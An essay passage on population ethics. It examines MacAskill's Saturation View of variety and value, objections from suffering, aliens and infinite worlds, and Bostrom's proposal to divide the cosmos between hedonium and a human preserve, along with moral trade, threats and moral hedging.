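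His second defence is better. Some experiences, such as creative insight or awe at the sublime, may not come in barely good versions, while a bicycle ride can be anything from wonderful to barely worth having. If few or no types of experience exist only in barely good versions, better experiences will span more types. Paolo Lammens, commenting on Forethought's announcement of the view, finds it equally plausible that barely good lives could take more forms than excellent ones. Nobody has a way to count the forms, so his defence still rests on an assumption about what kinds of minds are possible.

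The defence also works only for single experiences. A whole life can contain ecstasy, grief, love and agony that almost cancel out. Commenters have pointed out that enough such lives, all different, could illuminate the landscape as well as excellent lives do and still be barely worth living. MacAskill, who prefers to apply the theory to experiences rather than whole lives, accepts this version of the conclusion and doesn't find it repugnant. Chappell has a similar reaction to a vast world in which each life has only modest value but contributes something distinctive. People who objected to Muzak and potatoes because each person had so little to live for probably won't agree with them, though those who objected because the music was bad may.

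The preference for variety doesn't itself support a ceiling either. One reader of Forethought's newsletter asks why illumination shouldn't grow like a logarithm, which rises ever more slowly but never stops. Copies would still count for less and less, but enough barely good lives would eventually outweigh any number of excellent ones, though it would take far more of them than on the total view. MacAskill's draft justifies the ceiling on the grounds that there is only so much landscape to illuminate, but this makes the total finite only if the brightness at each point also has a limit. So variety makes it possible to escape the repugnant conclusion, but the escape depends mostly on the ceiling and the confinement of barely good experiences.

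### Better for no one

Elliott Thornley finds it obvious that Homogeneity is the better world. To turn it into Variety, we would have to make some particular person's life worse without making anyone else's better. We could tell that person the universe is now more varied, but nobody would benefit from the variety. Thornley quotes Bostrom's remark that we should ask how good a utopia is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

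MacAskill answers that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not whether each person is better off in Variety. He adds that if nothing can make a world better without benefiting someone, then art, knowledge and the natural environment have no value beyond their effects on welfare either. He is right, and anyone who agreed with Moore about the unseen mountains has already rejected Thornley's principle. But many people accept the principle, including its implication that the unseen mountains don't make the world better.

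Another reply is that Thornley's "particular person" exists only if the same people would exist either way, and a civilisation deciding which minds to build is usually choosing between different people. If it builds a botanist instead of one more swimmer, the botanist is not worse off than she would have been, and no extra swimmer exists to complain. Chappell makes a related point against the total view, whose supporters think a vast population of barely good lives is better than a small excellent one. If we choose the small population, nobody has missed out, so their reason for preferring the vast one must be impersonal, and they can't reject holism just for relying on impersonal reasons. They can still say that the welfare they count is always good for whoever has it, whereas variety across lives is never good for anyone.

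A critic can object to valuing variety by imagining two women in separate walled gardens who will never hear of each other. In the first world, one woman swims and the other listens to a song. In the second, both listen to the song. If all these experiences are equally good, neither woman has any reason of her own to prefer one world. It may seem that we could prefer the first world only by imagining ourselves watching both women and enjoying the contrast, which would mean counting the pleasure of a spectator who doesn't exist.

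But nobody in either garden experiences the sum of their welfare, and the total view still counts it. The critic may answer that a sum at least counts only things that somebody feels. That is a real difference, but it doesn't show that variety needs a spectator, because whether the two women are doing the same thing is as much a fact as how many women there are. The critic's suggestion that *our* preference comes from imagining the view from above is more plausible. Lammens adds that people may rate Homogeneity lower for being dull, a loss that the welfare figures already include.

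MacAskill's other argument compares people with moments. If someone chooses a long life of varied experiences over their best moment repeated, some of their moments will be less good than they could have been, but nobody thinks this is unfair to those moments. Utilitarians often hold that the boundaries between people matter no more than those between moments. On one test of impartiality, which MacAskill traces to C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare, the best world is the one that would be best for you if you had to live every life in it. Few people would choose to live the same life a trillion times, so this test seems to favor varied lives over copies of the best one.

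The comparison's weakness is that a varied life is richer for the person living it, while no one lives the whole of a population. MacAskill suggests, poetically, that perhaps we are all living one life. Even if we were, we wouldn't remember one part of it while living another. A commenter on Forethought's replies says they would choose the more amazing of two experiences every time if they couldn't remember having had it before. If someone feels the same way about the woman's thousandth evening in the garden, the comparison gives them no reason to want variety across lives.

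### A world with no one else in it

Perhaps Variety is better simply because its people are better off. Another reader of Forethought's newsletter points out that if everyone in Homogeneity is a copy of one person, the friends that person had in Variety don't exist there. Either each copy has imaginary friends, as in Nozick's experience machine, or the copies know one another and never meet anyone different. In the first case, they may be much worse off on a preference or objective list account. In the second, they are probably less happy as well.

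A strong objection to using MacAskill's two worlds as evidence is that the copies may lack friends. He stipulates that they are as well off as the best-off person in Variety, but they all have the same history, and it is hard to describe a good life with other people in it that everyone could live identically. A reader who senses that something is wrong with the copies' world may be reacting to the missing friends rather than to the lack of variety.

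The objection doesn't affect the theory itself, because a civilisation could copy whole communities, including their friendships, as it could with the Sacred Harp singers. Suppose one civilisation fills a galaxy with isolated copies of a much improved Earth, another fills a galaxy with flourishing planets that are all different, and welfare is the same in both. A commenter on MacAskill's replies doesn't find the copied Earths obviously worse, and suspects that the monoculture problem was always about welfare. People who still prefer the second galaxy need something like the Saturation View to explain why.

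However, the theory may not always support them. MacAskill prefers to apply it to experiences, and one Earth already contains an enormous range of those. How much worse the copied Earths are depends on how finely we divide experiences into types. One planet could cover most of the valuable types if the divisions are coarse, but if they are very fine, every slightly different afternoon adds a new type, and the view risks valuing trivial differences as a collector might.

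### The tycoon and the twin

A commenter named Vitalik worried about inequality. If a billion people have moderately good lives and nobody is rich, it might be better to give any extra resources to one person, who would then have the only life of its kind. MacAskill agrees that this can happen, but points out that welfare isn't part of an experience's type, so making someone richer adds variety only if it changes what their life is like. If two worlds are equally varied, the more equal one is never worse. But a world with more variety and less equality can be better overall, just as someone who values great art might prefer an unequal world with it to an equal one without it.

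Applying the theory to whole lives would make this problem much worse. An eccentric whose life was unlike anyone else's would have a stronger claim to help than an ordinary person in greater need. MacAskill gives this as a major reason for applying the theory to experiences rather than to lives, since an ordinary person's relief and an eccentric's relief may be experiences of the same type.

One reader, who has an identical twin with a very similar life, asks whether this gives him less moral worth than other people. In practice it wouldn't. *Replication Ethics* allows a measure of similarity on which all actual human lives are so different that none counts for less. MacAskill gets nearly the same result by making φ almost a straight line until the number of similar experiences is astronomical. One of his formulas still deviates from a straight line by only about one part in 10,000 when it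 is halfway to the ceiling. On these versions, the reader's life would count for noticeably less only if there were trillions of lives like it.

### When suffering becomes cheap

It is less clear what the view should imply about pain. MacAskill compares a Diverse Hell, where a great many people each suffer a different torture, with a Uniform Hell, where everyone suffers the worst of them. He is weakly inclined to think Diverse Hell is worse. Baum and Owe also thought it would be better for three people in agony to all have the same kind. A commenter called JKM imagines alternating the worst possible torture with a slightly milder one, and sees no reason to want anything but the least suffering.

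MacAskill could accommodate these views by treating all bad experiences as one type. Variety would then make no difference to how bad they were. But the badness of suffering would still saturate, and because all kinds of suffering would count toward the same limit, even a new kind of agony would add little if there was already enough of the others.

Saturation is the deeper problem. In the nine-cell model, a world containing only 54 units of suffering, all in the top type, is worth −5.4. Another 54 units of the same suffering would make it worse by less than 0.29. A pleasure of 0.3 units in any edge type would more than make up for that, so the model implies that adding both would be better than adding neither. Yet the agony is as bad for the new victims as it was for the first. Bramble's theory led to a similar conclusion about the woman who relived an hour of agony, and the conclusion is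 no easier to believe when different people suffer the hours.

Chappell sees a practical version of the same problem in factory farming. If the hens have almost identical experiences, his diversity principle implies that their suffering matters less in total than we would expect, which he finds disconcerting. On MacAskill's nearly straight φ, the discount would be negligible for real farms, but it would still be significant if the number of hens were astronomical.

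MacAskill considers letting suffering add up without limit, while happiness saturates. Extra suffering would then keep its full weight, but enough slight pain, in lives only just not worth living, would outweigh any amount of bliss. The smallest chance of a sufficiently vast quantity of suffering would also outweigh everything else. MacAskill argues that any view that ranks gambles by their expected value without letting such tiny chances dominate will sometimes give extra suffering very little weight. He rightly regards the treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against his theory. Someone who wants variety to matter might do better to let only good experiences saturate and find another way to deal with small probabilities.

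### Depending on distant aliens

If the value of an experience depends on how many others resemble it, what we ought to do may depend on people we will never meet. In a comment on Forethought's announcement, Tobias Häberli considers someone who has a deep, meaningful and happy life. On this view, that life would add almost no value if enough people elsewhere in the universe have had similar experiences, and nobody on Earth could ever find out whether they have.

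Any theory that gives up separability will have some dependence of this kind, including more familiar theories. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2024) describes a world of ten billion people at welfare 1. On the average view, raising them all to 2 is better than creating any number of new people at 1.5. But if there is also a vast population elsewhere with an average welfare of 0, the average view approaches one that adds up how far each life is above 0. Creating the new people is then better if there are more than about 6.7 billion of them.

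MacAskill argues that his view handles the dependence of our choices on alien experiences better than most views do. If alien experiences are very unlike ours, they fall in different parts of the landscape of possible experiences and make no difference to what we should do. If they are similar, he thinks the dependence is reasonable. If a perfect replica of ancient Egypt had already existed trillions of times, it would seem natural to create something new instead of another replica. This is plausible for whole societies, but less so for an individual Egyptian woman in the next replica, who would enjoy her evening as much as the first one did.

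An infinite universe makes the difficulty much worse. If every type of experience already has infinitely many duplicates somewhere, each type already contributes as much value as it can, and nothing we do can make the world better or worse. One reader concludes that even murder would not change how good the world is. MacAskill accepts that we may live in such a world.

He offers two responses. We could accept that a fully illuminated world is perfect and can't be improved. Or we could measure intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities, so that one more happy experience always adds an infinitesimal amount. He leans towards the second. That approach ranks worlds correctly, since a murder makes the world worse, but an infinitesimal loss is far too small to explain why murder is terrible.

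The theory can still guide someone unsure whether the universe is like this. She should act as if it isn't, because her choices would then matter in the ordinary way, whereas they would otherwise make at most an infinitesimal difference. The theory also has an advantage over the total view if only some types are infinitely common. In a universe with infinitely many copies of one blissful mind, adding a few people who live quite differently makes the world better on MacAskill's view, while the simplest version of the total view gives an infinite total with or without them.

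### What a new garden illuminates

On the version MacAskill prefers, art and gardens have value only through the experiences they make possible. He suggests that Michelangelo's *David* was special because it made a new type of experience possible, which doesn't require marble to have value in itself. On this version, a garden nobody visits adds no value. A simulated garden is worth as much as a real one if it gives people the same experiences, unless we count contact with reality as part of an experience's type.

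The theory can also take achievements or acts of appreciation as its basic units, if these are good for people beyond the feelings they produce. The work of making a garden could then count as well as the pleasure of walking in it, as long as the work is good for the gardener.

Even on the narrower version, the experience of beauty has a more secure place than it does under hedonism. The engineer who built hedonium kept the music only if it was the most efficient source of pleasure. Here, if the experience of following a fugue is far from simple bliss in the landscape, no amount of bliss can replace the value the fugue would have added. A civilisation that never made music would miss out on that value, and the size of the loss would depend on *C(s)*, the maximum value of each type. MacAskill leaves those maximums open, so the theory doesn't settle whether beauty is a large or small part of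 what the universe could be worth.

This view also gives no priority to the kinds of beauty we already know. MacAskill thinks that a future full of joyful and very different lives might still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if they were all recognisably human in origin. Once there were enough gardens and string quartets, the view would favour using the next star's energy for minds with kinds of experience that no human could have.

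## A cosmos divided between hedonium and gardens

A hedonist would use the energy of an additional star to make hedonium, and people who already had all the gardens and string quartets they wanted might let her. Bostrom described roughly this division of the universe in *Superintelligence* (2014). He was considering an AI that may do only what morality permits, and supposed that morality turned out to be hedonistic, which might mean converting everything within reach into hedonium.

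Bostrom pointed out that the AI could achieve "a nearly-as-great good (in fractional terms)" if it spared "a small preserve, say the Milky Way". A hundred billion other galaxies would still be used to produce pleasure, while humans and other animals could live in wonderful civilisations in the Milky Way for billions of years. The preserve would also have plenty of room for gardens, though Bostrom didn't mention them.

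### What each side gives up

Suppose a hedonist values hedonium in proportion to how much of it there is. If she gives up one galaxy, she loses about one part in 100 billion of the value she could have had. The loss is slightly smaller than that because people in the preserve also feel pleasure, but on the earlier figures a rich life contains only a hundredth as much pleasure as hedonium that uses the same energy.

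The outcome for a lover of gardens depends on whether a second galaxy of gardens would be worth as much to him as the first. If it would, one galaxy gives him only one part in 100 billion of the value he could have had. But the value may level off as gardens are added. Suppose that *n* galaxies of gardens are worth *n*/(*n* + 0.01), so that a hundredth of a galaxy gives him half the maximum value. One galaxy then gives him 99 per cent of it.

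| Share of the best possible outcome | All hedonium | Milky Way preserve | All gardens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonist | 100% | 99.999999999% | 1% |
| Gardener, value in proportion | 0% | 0.000000001% | 100% |
| Gardener, value levels off | 0% | 99% | 100% |

If the gardener needed a thousand galaxies to get halfway, the preserve would get him only 0.1 per cent of the way. A larger preserve could still satisfy him while taking little from the hedonist. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99 per cent of resources to digital minds that are extremely efficient at turning them into welfare, and 0.01 per cent to humans. On the total view, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom think that, from an ordinary human perspective, it may also be at least 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything. A 0.01 per cent share of a hundred billion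 galaxies is ten million, which is enough for the gardener.

Haggstrom objects to judging the preserve by the fraction of the cosmos it takes up. He argues that because the preserve makes a difference only to the Milky Way, what happens elsewhere is irrelevant to the choice. Choosing the preserve might mean choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He compares the appeal to fractions to excusing a murder on the grounds that over 7 billion other people are still alive. He admits, however, that he too would prefer the preserve.

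He is right about a hedonist who can simply choose between the two universes. On the total view, a lot of pleasure elsewhere doesn't make a loss smaller. But the fraction she would concede matters if she can't be sure of getting her way. If insisting on every galaxy carries a one-in-a-million risk of getting none, the expected loss from insisting is 100,000 times the loss from conceding the Milky Way.

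### People whom one galaxy doesn't satisfy

A gardener who wants only one galaxy can still object to what happens in the others. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, describes someone who needs only their own "neck of the woods" to be as they want it, provided the rest of the future contains nothing morally repugnant. The division meets that condition if the gardener thinks hedonium is merely worthless, like bare rock, but not if he finds it repugnant, because hedonium would fill a hundred billion other galaxies.

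Someone who wants beauty everywhere (the second row of the table) gets almost nothing she wants from the division. Someone who wants variety everywhere does little better. If she picked two galaxies at random, the chance that one would contain hedonium and the other gardens is about one in 50 billion. The division would suit her better if she cared only about how many kinds of thing exist somewhere, since one galaxy has room for a great many. But on the Saturation View, which gives less and less value to further experiences of a similar type, nearly all the hedonium would waste galaxies that could have held kinds of experience found in neither the gardens nor the hedonium.

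### Easygoing and fussy views

In *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, August 2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how many possible futures come close to the best one. They describe a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion people alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. People can choose among many cultures, science keeps advancing, and the Earth is a natural paradise.

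The essay calls a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. It measures value by comparing gambles, so common-sense utopia falls short if a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. A view is easygoing if it implies that a wide range of futures are close to the best, and fussy if it implies that only a narrow range are.

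The hedonist with the total view is fussy because she needs people to use nearly every galaxy in almost exactly the most efficient way. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views on which value levels off are fussy too, although the modest gardener seems easygoing. If the limit applies to the whole universe, including distant aliens, humanity's contribution is so small that its value is still roughly proportional to the resources it uses. Such a view can therefore be easygoing only if the limit applies to humanity's contribution alone.

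Even then, much depends on how we count bad things. Suppose the value of good things and the disvalue of bad things level off separately and in the same way, and one flourishing star system is enough to achieve half of all possible value. One star system of misery then does half of all possible damage, so a single bad system among the 10²² stars within reach would prevent a mostly great future. A gardener who finds hedonium repugnant is therefore not easygoing if he counts it as a bad thing in this way.

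He could instead subtract the bad from the good before the total levels off. That makes his view easygoing. But if the future contains vast and nearly equal amounts of good and bad, a tiny change in the balance could take it from no better than extinction to nearly perfect. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible and conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

They acknowledge that this conclusion isn't intuitive. Many people would refuse the coin toss, which by this definition makes their view easygoing. The essay replies that the views that justify refusing have strange implications elsewhere. But the alternative, that value is proportional to resources, has strange implications too. It implies that a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who is more confident in rejecting that gamble than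 in any principle about adding up goods and bads has a reasonable case for staying easygoing.

In the discussion thread, Moorhouse warns against thinking a future is barren because it has only a tiny fraction of the best possible value. The joy and discovery in such a future would be real, and might far exceed everything people have enjoyed so far.

### If beauty or diversity is a factor

In the essay's toy model, a future's score is the product of five independent factors. The average future scores about 0.03, and a quarter of futures score more than 0.034. The best feasible future, defined as the best in a thousand, scores about 0.48. The average future is therefore about 7 per cent as good as the best feasible one, and fewer than 2 per cent of futures are at least half as good as the best feasible one.

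The essay names diversity, happiness and autonomy as possible factors. A future could then fall far short if it held happy, free clones, who lack diversity, or a wide variety of happy engineered drones, who lack autonomy. A universe of perfectly uniform hedonium is worth nothing, however blissful, if hedonium scores 0 for diversity, or if beauty is a factor and hedonium has none.

The value the model gives Bostrom's divided universe depends on whether we multiply the factors within each galaxy or once for the whole universe. Suppose that happiness and diversity are the only factors, and that everyone in the Milky Way is as happy as possible. If we multiply within each galaxy and add the results, each galaxy of hedonium has a happiness of 1 but a diversity of 0, so its value is 0. Only the Milky Way has any value, and the universe achieves one part in 100 billion of what it could. If we multiply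 once for the whole universe, happiness is 1, and diversity might also be close to 1 if what counts is how many kinds of life exist anywhere, which would make the same universe nearly perfect.

The figure of 0.03 also depends on assumptions that are easy to question:

- Each factor can fall to 0. If a complete lack of beauty could cost the future only half its value, so that this factor ran from 0.5 to 1, the expected value would be about 0.047.
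- The factors are independent. A society wise enough to get one of them right might well get the others right. If all five always had the same score, the expected value would be about 0.17.
- There are five of them. Splitting beauty into art and nature would make six and halve the expected value to about 0.016, though nothing about the future would have changed.

The first assumption matters most for beauty. Moorhouse and MacAskill support their model by comparing the future to a life that goes well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression. One such problem can spoil a life, but plenty of people who get nothing from music or gardens have excellent lives. The comparison therefore makes it plausible that suffering can ruin a future, but gives much less reason to think that a lack of beauty can. The model also can't represent a future worse than nothing, because the product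 of its factors is never below 0.

### Trading galaxies

Hedonists and gardeners could agree on Bostrom's division without settling who is right. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, describes a hypothetical society in which most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

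This is an example of moral trade, in which people exchange things because they have different ideas of what would make the world better. Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so he agrees to recycle if she stops littering. Similarly, if gardeners owned half the galaxies but not the Milky Way, they would swap billions of distant galaxies for it. The hedonists wouldn't mind, because hedonium is as good in one place as another.

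Trade achieves much less when each side sees value as growing in proportion to the resources used. If each owns half the galaxies and wants to fill all of them with a different thing, they have nothing to swap. They could look for a hybrid that both value. Suppose an engineer could design a listener who, for the same energy, provided 80 per cent as much pleasure as hedonium and 80 per cent as much of what a music lover values. Filling all the galaxies with these listeners would take both sides from about 50 per cent of their ideal to 80. But the listeners who followed a fugue in the earlier example had only a fifth as much pleasure per unit of energy as hedonium, so the hedonists would refuse to switch.

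People who nearly agree may have even less to offer each other. Forethought gives the example of two people who both value worship but have different gods. Each might gain more by trading with an environmentalist than with the other. Likewise, two groups of hedonists with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might each do better trading with a modest gardener than with each other.

Partly because of arguments like these, MacAskill raised his estimate of how much of its potential value the future will achieve if humanity survives. He had put it below 1 per cent, and now puts it between 5 and 10 per cent.

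A bargain can also begin with a threat. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the world is worse by his standards than if she had never existed. If he gives in, he loses resources he would have put to good use. Gardeners who care about a single galaxy may be easy to threaten, since everything they value is in one place.

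Even rare threats could do enormous harm. If people used one thousandth of all resources to carry them out, and each unit spent on suffering did a thousand times as much harm as a unit spent on pleasure did good, the harm would cancel out the good done with everything else. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied the problem closely, and that others are reluctant to publish on it because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. They recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if this means giving up a lot. Their optimism about trade depends heavily on whether threats can be prevented.

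### When everyone chooses the same life

Trade can also fail when each person acts sensibly on their own. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) defines a moral public good as something that many people want to exist for moral reasons. Each of them benefits whether or not they helped pay for it, so they tend to leave the funding to others.

MacAskill suggests in his replies to comments on the Saturation View that variety could be such a good. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, and each can fill it with the best possible kind of life, worth 100 to the owner, or with a distinctive kind worth 99. They all value variety, so each distinctive galaxy is worth an extra 0.00001 to every owner. Anyone who switches alone loses 1 and gains only 0.00001, so they all choose the same best life and get 100. If they all switched, each would get 99 plus 10, or 109.

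An agreement would be hard to keep, because anyone who stuck with the best life while everyone else switched would get almost 110. A contract that took effect only if everybody signed would fail if one person refused. If it needed only 90 per cent of them to sign, each person could hope that enough others would. *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers taxation the most reliable solution. It also notes that a person could edit her own mind so that she no longer cared about the good, and nobody would then ask her to contribute. If everyone did this to avoid contributing to variety, nobody would care about variety any more and the universe would be uniform.

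The example also requires people to value variety. If they are all hedonists, they lose nothing by their own standards when they choose the same life. Cooperation could also make the universe less varied. In the essay's main example, each of a million people would most like to fill a galaxy with simulations of themselves, but they all value something else, perhaps hedonium, a thousandth as much. If they all agree to produce it, each gets a million galaxies of it instead of one galaxy of themselves, which makes everyone a thousand times better off by their own standards. But the galaxies are then all the same, when each would have been devoted to a different person.

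### Hedging between theories

Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons for dividing resources, including the balance of power, respect for moral disagreement, and hedging against moral error. Hedging would give even someone with total control a reason to divide resources.

Suppose a hedonist is 99 per cent sure of hedonism and gives the modest gardener a 1 per cent chance of being right. If she counts the best possible universe as worth 1 on either theory, sparing the Milky Way has an expected gain of about 0.01 and an expected loss of only about one part in 100 billion, so she should spare it. But she could instead treat a galaxy of hedonium, if hedonism is true, as worth the same as a galaxy of gardens if the gardener is right. Sparing the Milky Way then loses 0.99 of a galaxy's value in expectation and gains only 0.01, so she shouldn't do it.

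*No Easy Eutopia* gives a reason to doubt the first method. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Someone using that method would then have had to give theories with no upper limit on value less than a billionth of their previous weight in any choice of a fixed size, which seems absurd. The second method has a different problem, because theories with no limit can dominate decisions even when she thinks they are probably false. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that she should set aside at least something for existing people, though they don't defend a particular way of comparing the theories.

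The hedge also depends on the value of gardens levelling off as more resources go to them. Suppose instead that value rose in proportion to resources on both theories, and that she thought hedonism 60 per cent likely and the other theory 40 per cent likely. If each theory's best universe counts as 1, an all-hedonium universe would have an expected value of 0.6 and an even split only 0.5. She would do best to put everything into the theory she thought more likely, unless she also wanted to avoid the risk of getting everything wrong.

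Someone who hedges in this way doesn't have to think variety is good. If she became certain of hedonism, she would want to convert the Milky Way too, whereas someone who values variety for its own sake would still have a reason to keep the gardens. Hedging also doesn't require the gardens to differ from one another. If the rival theory valued only beauty, she could fill the preserve with copies of one small garden.
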